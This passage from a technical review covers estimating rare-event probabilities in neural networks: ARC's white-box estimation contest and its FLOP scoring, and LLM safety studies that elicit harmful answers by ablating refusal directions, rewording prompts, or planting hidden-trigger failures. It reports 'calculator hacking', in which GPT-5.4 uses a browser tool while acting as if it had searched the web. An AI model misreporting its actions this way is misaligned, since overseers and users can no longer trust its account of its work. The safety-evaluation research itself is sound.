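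Comparisons with naive sampling also mean less as p falls. At p = 1/(10,000N), naive sampling needs 10,000 times its budget to match the squared error of always answering 0. A large and growing speed-up over naive sampling is impressive only when the relative error is well below 100%, as it was here at p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

### A contest with a FLOP counter

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which participants submitted programs that estimate the mean outputs of random ReLU networks. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

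The contest had a warm-up round and two phases with prizes, described in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last two columns of this table are calculated from the others and count only matrix multiplications.

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOPs per network | Naive runs within the budget | Layers divided by width |
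|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 65,000 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 65,000 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,536 | 1/64 |

The budget is almost the same number of runs as Wu and Hilton allowed for each target token. The reference values come from a billion samples per network, about 15,000 times the budget. Sampling noise in these values means that even a perfect estimator would have some mean squared error. AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* puts this noise floor at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the warm-up networks, which is the average variance of an output, 0.18, divided by a billion.

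AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* gives the score for one network as

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the compute used and B is the budget. A lower score is better, and the final score is an average over networks. If a program exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros and sets the multiplier to 1.

Multiplying error by compute is the same idea as work-normalised variance, so a naive sampler gets the same score whether it uses all of the budget or a tenth of it. The floor of 0.1 stops a program from getting a near-perfect score by returning a constant and using almost no compute.

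The floor can also reverse a ranking. Covariance propagation, one of AIcrowd's example programs, has a squared error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the warm-up networks and uses 404 million FLOPs, or 0.6% of the budget. With the same compute, naive sampling could do about 385 runs, and its squared error would be about 13 times as high. But the floor raises covariance propagation's counted compute to 10% of the budget, which gives it a score of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Naive sampling that uses between 10% and 100% of the budget gets a slightly better score, about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

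### Computation outside the counter

A library called flopscope counts the FLOPs of every operation that a program performs through it. In Phase 1, programs could also compute in other ways, such as with compiled code, but the grader timed this work and counted it against the budget. The scoring page gives a rate of 10¹¹ FLOPs per second, so 2.7 seconds of such work would use up the whole Phase 1 budget.

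A fixed rate undercounts the compute used by code that runs faster than that rate and overcounts the compute used by slower code. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of published methods by the participant jamesrahenry, reports that each call outside the counter added the equivalent of about 0.6 million FLOPs, and that double-precision arithmetic counted for twice as much as single precision. One team improved its score by 3% just by rewriting its program to produce exactly the same outputs with less measured compute.

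Phase 2 prohibited computation outside flopscope, except for tasks such as loops and bookkeeping, which programs could do in ordinary Python for up to 0.4 seconds per network. AIcrowd warned that doing real arithmetic in that time could still lead to disqualification. Its stated reason for the rule was that accuracy for a fixed amount of computation is meaningful only if everyone's computation is counted the same way.

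Under the stricter rule, the counter could still assign the wrong amount of compute to the operations it recorded. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner), an organiser said that AIcrowd planned to fix problems participants had reported and rescore the affected entries before Phase 2 closed. Anyone who reports results in FLOPs faces a smaller version of this problem and should publish the counting rules with the results.

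### Deep networks favoured sampling

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. This does not refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithms, not the entries in any one phase. It fits the earlier evidence that cumulant propagation gets worse with depth. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Tracking fourth-order cumulants at 32 layers ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

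The most successful published entries spread their inputs more evenly than random sampling does. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a program that runs each network on a fixed, balanced set of inputs. Its score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ was 4.2 times better than plain sampling's. Other teams used cumulants to support a sampler, for example by identifying units that are almost always off and need no further computation.

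The leaders of the public ranking did not publish their methods. According to the census, their squared errors were a few billionths. That is close to the noise in the reference, so a program might be fitting the reference's errors as well as the true means. The 50 public networks also seem to have been unusually easy. In 20,000 random draws from the full set of networks, only 0.19% were as easy as the public selection. AIcrowd guarded against both problems by basing the prizes only on new networks, which it would generate after each phase from private random seeds.

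For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to make cumulant propagation more competitive. If the conjectured error of (L/n)ᴷ is right, the change reduces the squared error at K = 3 by a factor of 512. It also returns the ratio of depth to width to 1/64, as in ARC's experiments with four hidden layers.

Cumulant propagation did much better there. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a third-order program that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard during Phase 2. Its squared error was 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ and it used a quarter of the budget, which gave it a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling would score about 10⁻⁶, roughly 200 times worse, according to a calculation for very wide networks. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that, at small budgets, mixing 75% of a covariance-propagation estimate with 25% of a sampling estimate scored about 25% better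 than the paper's baseline.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A participant posted that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but no final ranking for either phase seems to be public yet. The public scores show that the best type of method depends heavily on the network's shape, but they don't establish which entry was best.

### Means and rare probabilities

The contest scores estimates of means, and a method that scores very well may still be useless for rare events. The typical error of 504aldo's program is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the square root of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸. An error of that size hardly matters for a mean near 1, but it is 150 times as large as a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the contest had used the same score for such a probability, an answer of 0 would have had a squared error of 10⁻¹², which is below the noise floor.

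The sampling methods that did well in Phase 1 are unlikely to help with rare events either. Spreading inputs evenly reduces the error of an average when every input contributes to it. But if p = 10⁻⁷, 65,000 inputs will almost certainly contain no example of the event, however evenly they are spread. Cumulant propagation is more likely to help, since ARC's threshold experiment used the same kind of network.

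Much of the contest's design would suit a rare-event version. The organisers could keep the FLOP counter, the private test networks and the published noise floor, but replace the final ReLU with a threshold and score estimates with a loss based on the ratio of p̂ to p. They would also need a rule for zero and negative estimates. A billion reference samples would measure p = 10⁻⁷ with a relative error of 10%. Entries based on importance sampling and splitting would fill the main gap in ARC's comparison.

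Trained networks are much harder, because training can create the departures from a normal distribution that cumulant propagation ignores. Suppose three independent features each have a value of 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise, and a unit switches on when their sum exceeds 2.5. All three must be present, so the true probability is 10⁻⁹. The sum has a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.055, which puts the threshold about 46 standard deviations above the mean. The third-order formula gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

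An estimator given the information that the unit checks for three independent features could multiply their probabilities and get the right answer immediately. ARC hopes to supply this kind of information as "advice". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, turn it into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. Wu and colleagues tried only a very small version of the last step. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising a cumulant-propagation estimate of the error. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

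## How estimates are checked on larger language models

Measuring a reference probability takes far more compute for whole responses than for single tokens. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters gives 300-token responses to a 30-token prompt. Measuring p = 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 10% takes a million responses, or about 13 hours on the single processor assumed in the earlier time estimates. Each prompt also needs its own responses, whereas Wu and Hilton used one set of random inputs to measure reference probabilities for every token at once. For 313 prompts, the size of one common test set, this would take about five and a half months. Researchers therefore check their estimates against much smaller samples, or against quantities they can calculate without sampling.

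### Random prompts and random responses

A rare failure can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlucky draw of tokens. Let p(x) be the probability that a sampled response to the prompt x has the property in question. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. If the prompts are also random, the overall probability p is the average of p(x) over the prompts.

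Two models with the same average failure probability can fail in different ways. Suppose that p(x) is 10⁻⁶ for every prompt in one model, while in another it is 1 for one prompt in a million and 0 for the rest. If each model responds once to each of a million random prompts, each has a 63% chance of failing at least once. But an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts can make the second model fail every time, while no choice of prompt makes the first more likely to fail. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would normally never produce the first model's failures.

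Random sampling and the wording of the prompt both affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They also had another model, Grok-3, reword each request in 25 ways. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19, so even a perfect estimate for one prompt can be far from the probability for a slightly different one.

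### Small counts as a reference

Four studies show what researchers currently use as a reference. Two were mentioned above, and the others are *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) and the test of Logit Path Extrapolation, which extrapolates failure rates between two versions of a model. Where the reference is a count of responses, the fifth column gives the probability at which that many responses would contain one example on average.

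| Study | Models | Data for the estimate | Reference data | Rarest event checked | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | four Claude models | 100 to 1,000 queries | 10,000 to 90,000 queries | worst of 90,000 queries | a factor of 50 on average |
| Angell and colleagues | five open models | 1,000 responses per request | 10,000 responses per request | 10⁻⁴ | most estimates close to the reference |
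| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories-8M | about 8 million responses | 4.2 million responses | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | rarest estimates probably right to an order of magnitude |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Qwen 3 4B | 10 to 100 responses per mixture | 100,000 responses per prompt | 10⁻⁵ | ranking only |

Angell and colleagues build an importance sampler by weakening a model's tendency to refuse. They find a direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it. To keep the sampler close to the original model, they can also mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They report a 10- to 20-fold saving over naive sampling.

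Their reference is unreliable for the rarest events. One harmful response in 10,000 gives a reference of 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. They also excluded every request with no harmful responses in the reference, which removed 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. This creates the same selection bias as in the small-transformer references. A request with p = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 tries, and if it does, its reference is at least ten times too high. An accurate estimate would then look like an underestimate. The exclusion also hides large overestimates, such as an estimate of 10⁻² for a request with no harmful responses in 10,000.

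Some of the estimates that Angell and colleagues report are far too small for them to check. For one request to Phi-4, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², compared with 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a rewording. The higher figure is easy to check, and for each of the riskiest rewordings, the results from 200 ordinary responses agreed with the importance sampler's estimate. The lower figure may be right, or the sampler may have missed the most likely form of harmful answer. The comparison with the reference can't show which is true, because it treats every estimate below 10⁻⁶ as 10⁻⁶.

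Logit Path Extrapolation also uses a weakened model, but it extrapolates instead of reweighting samples. It mixes the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version with its refusal direction removed, and measures how often several mixtures comply with a harmful prompt. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those rates and extends it to the unmodified model. If three equally spaced mixtures comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the next one should comply 0.01% of the time.

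The test used prompts for which the model complied in none of 100 responses. The score measured how well the estimates separated prompts with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from prompts with none, so it doesn't show how large the error in p̂ typically is. The grouping also depends partly on chance, because a prompt with p = 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers in 100,000. Extrapolation scored better than importance sampling, but the importance sampler drew every response from the fully weakened model, without the tuning that gave Angell and colleagues their lowest errors. The test therefore doesn't show that extrapolation is better than their method.

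The straight line can fail if the two versions misbehave differently. Suppose the original model gives harmful instructions openly with probability 10⁻⁶ and inside a fictional story with probability 10⁻⁵. If weakening its refusals makes only the open answers more common, the line will give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, which is 11 times too low.

Studies of harmful answers also depend on a judge, usually another language model, to decide which responses are harmful. If the true probability is p and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless responses, the measured probability is roughly p + f. With p = 10⁻⁶ and f = 10⁻⁴, it is about 100 times too high. The reference has the same error, so comparing the estimate with it would not reveal the problem. People can catch false alarms by reading the few responses the judge flags, but harmful responses it misses are much harder to find among all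 the harmless ones.

### Calculating instead of counting

Jones and colleagues avoid most of the counting by choosing one exact response in advance. A single run of the model then gives the probability of that response, however small, as the product of its token probabilities. They calculated this probability for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each substance. They then tried to use a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of the response among tens of thousands of queries.

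The forecasts use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let Q(n) be the level of p(x) that only one query in n exceeds. For many distributions, −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n when n is large, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of Q(n) by the same factor. If Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶, the factor is 0.75, and the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for Q(10,000) and 10⁻³·³⁷⁵, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, for Q(100,000).

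Extending this line magnifies small errors in the sample. If Q(1,000) were 10⁻⁷ instead, the forecast for Q(100,000) would be 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, almost 100 times lower. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in each sample, so one unusual query can have a large effect on the forecast.

Of the forecasts of the highest p(x), 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

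The probability of one exact response is only a proxy for the probability of a harmful one, because a model can give the same instructions in countless wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and 100 or 500 sampled responses to each. They counted a response as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. But 500 responses are too few to measure a p(x) much below 1/500, so this result is evidence about prompts that fail fairly often. In all their tests, they drew the later queries from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

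### Below the reach of ordinary sampling

Dorman and colleagues estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, continues one fixed prompt with text that is very hard to read. They measured reading difficulty with a standard formula based on the lengths of words and sentences. This section includes the study despite the model's small size because the event concerns a complete 100-token response.

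The sampler starts with a response, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always accepts an ending that makes the text harder to read, and sometimes accepts one that makes it easier. The test used ten strengths of this bias toward hard text and ten of the reverse bias toward easy text, then reweighted the results to recover the ordinary distribution. All of this sampling used about as many tokens as the 4.2 million ordinary responses.

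For the hardest texts, the ordinary sample contains few or no examples, so Dorman and colleagues rely on internal checks. They compare separate runs, test whether neighbouring strengths produce overlapping sets of responses, and compare the first half of each run with the whole. Some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their full value when whole runs were used instead of halves. They conclude that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

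As with the one-sided random walk, internal checks can all pass even if every run misses the same responses. Dorman and colleagues saw runs with a strong preference get stuck in text that repeated one syllable dozens of times. This may also explain why the method found none of the rarest events in Yang and colleagues' test.

Like splitting, the method needs a score that changes gradually. For a yes-or-no event like an unsafe answer, Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute score, such as the number of suspicious words. That score would not guide the sampler towards an unsafe answer that contained none of those words.

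### Checks without a full reference

Comparing two estimators is useful mainly when they disagree, because at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if they share an assumption. The importance sampler of Angell and colleagues and Logit Path Extrapolation both weaken refusals by removing a direction from the activations, so both could miss a failure unrelated to refusal. If they also share a judge, it would add the same error to both estimates.

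Importance sampling can provide a lower limit on p. Its estimate, p̂, is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that p̂ is 20 or more times p is at most 1 in 20. With 95% confidence, p is therefore at least p̂/20. Naive sampling provides an upper limit. If the importance sampler gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵ and 100,000 ordinary responses contain no failures, p lies between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ with at least 90% confidence. The lower limit holds only if the tester fixes the sampler's settings before drawing the final sample, and both limits depend on the judge being right. This lower limit can't be used with Logit Path Extrapolation, because nobody has shown that its estimates are correct on average.

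Another partial check is to test a method on events common enough to count and then use it on rarer ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often random prompts make a model write more than 20,000 tokens or repeat itself endlessly. They tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on long responses. In the four cases they compared with naive sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

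Kim and colleagues made a reference practical to compute by limiting the set of inputs rather than using a smaller model. They wrote about 100,000 versions of each of nine maths problems, stored 16 to 40 answers to every version, and drew repeatedly from the stored answers. This let them run 100 experiments to test whether their 99% confidence intervals contained the reference. But they reported only the estimates whose intervals contained it at least 98% of the time, so their results can't show how often the intervals miss the reference. They also left out combinations of model and problem in which the model failed too few times, and most of the remaining failure rates were 0.01% or higher.

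A method that passes a test at moderate rarity can fail on rarer events if they have a different main cause. Suppose the chance of exceeding a severity level t is 10⁻ᵗ + 10⁻⁷, where the second term comes from a hidden trigger. At t = 5, the trigger adds only 1% to that probability, and a reference sample would almost certainly not reveal it. Extending the trend to t = 9 gives 10⁻⁹, which is about 100 times too low.

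Deployment data can provide a much larger reference for checking estimates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a newer model write the next response, and compared the newer model's rate of misbehaviour with its rate after release. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall.

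The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A better estimator would only have given a more precise estimate of the rate in the simulation. Rarity also limited the forecasts, since a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

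Planting failures of known frequency, as suggested earlier for small transformers, would also work for whole responses. Suppose that a program normally answers with the original model, but with probability 10⁻⁶ it has a second model write the whole response, and the second model prints a random string chosen in advance half the time. The original model would practically never print that string, so p is 5 × 10⁻⁷. An estimator that uses only token probabilities can treat the program as a single model, because the probability of each response is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. Estimators that use activations would need a single network trained to produce the failure.

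A failure planted through training may be much easier to find than a natural one, because it usually has a single cause and the training may leave a strong trace in the activations. Success on planted failures is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on natural ones.

### What the small-model results support

None of the four larger-model studies ran the estimators from the small-transformer benchmark. The only direct evidence of how model size affects those estimators is the change in their rankings across models with one, two and four layers.

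Of the two importance samplers in Wu and Hilton's tests, ITGIS scored better on the one-layer model and MHIS scored better on the two- and four-layer models, which could be an effect of size. Parulekar and Liu's results show no such trend. Under their symmetric loss, GA-AMLS had a large lead over QLD on the one-layer model, almost none on the two-layer model, and a lead again on the four-layer model.

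There is also only one trained network of each size, so a change in ranking between sizes could come from random variation in training rather than from size. Training several networks of each size would separate these two explanations. This would be practical because each reference run for such a small model takes only hours.

The small-model results are enough to show that a method can fail, and how. If an independence assumption produces large errors in a one-layer model, a developer has good reason to doubt it in a larger one. They are not enough to predict which method will be best on a model with 30 or more layers. That would require assuming that:

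- each method's errors change steadily with size, although the rankings already changed between one and four layers
- the last layer's activations keep similar tails and similar dependence between coordinates, which matters most for QLD and GA-AMLS
- gradients still lead from ordinary inputs to the rare ones, even after safety training
- a ranking based on single tokens and incoherent inputs also holds for whole responses to readable prompts
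- real failures resemble the accidents in the benchmark more than hidden triggers.

Parulekar and Liu give a reason to doubt the second assumption. Language-model activations contain extreme outliers, and these can survive whitening.

Researchers could test the first two assumptions on moderately rare tokens without much compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, ten million naive runs on 30-token inputs would take about half a day on the same processor. These runs would measure the probability of every target token with p = 10⁻⁵ to within about 10%, and researchers could then run all five estimators on those tokens.
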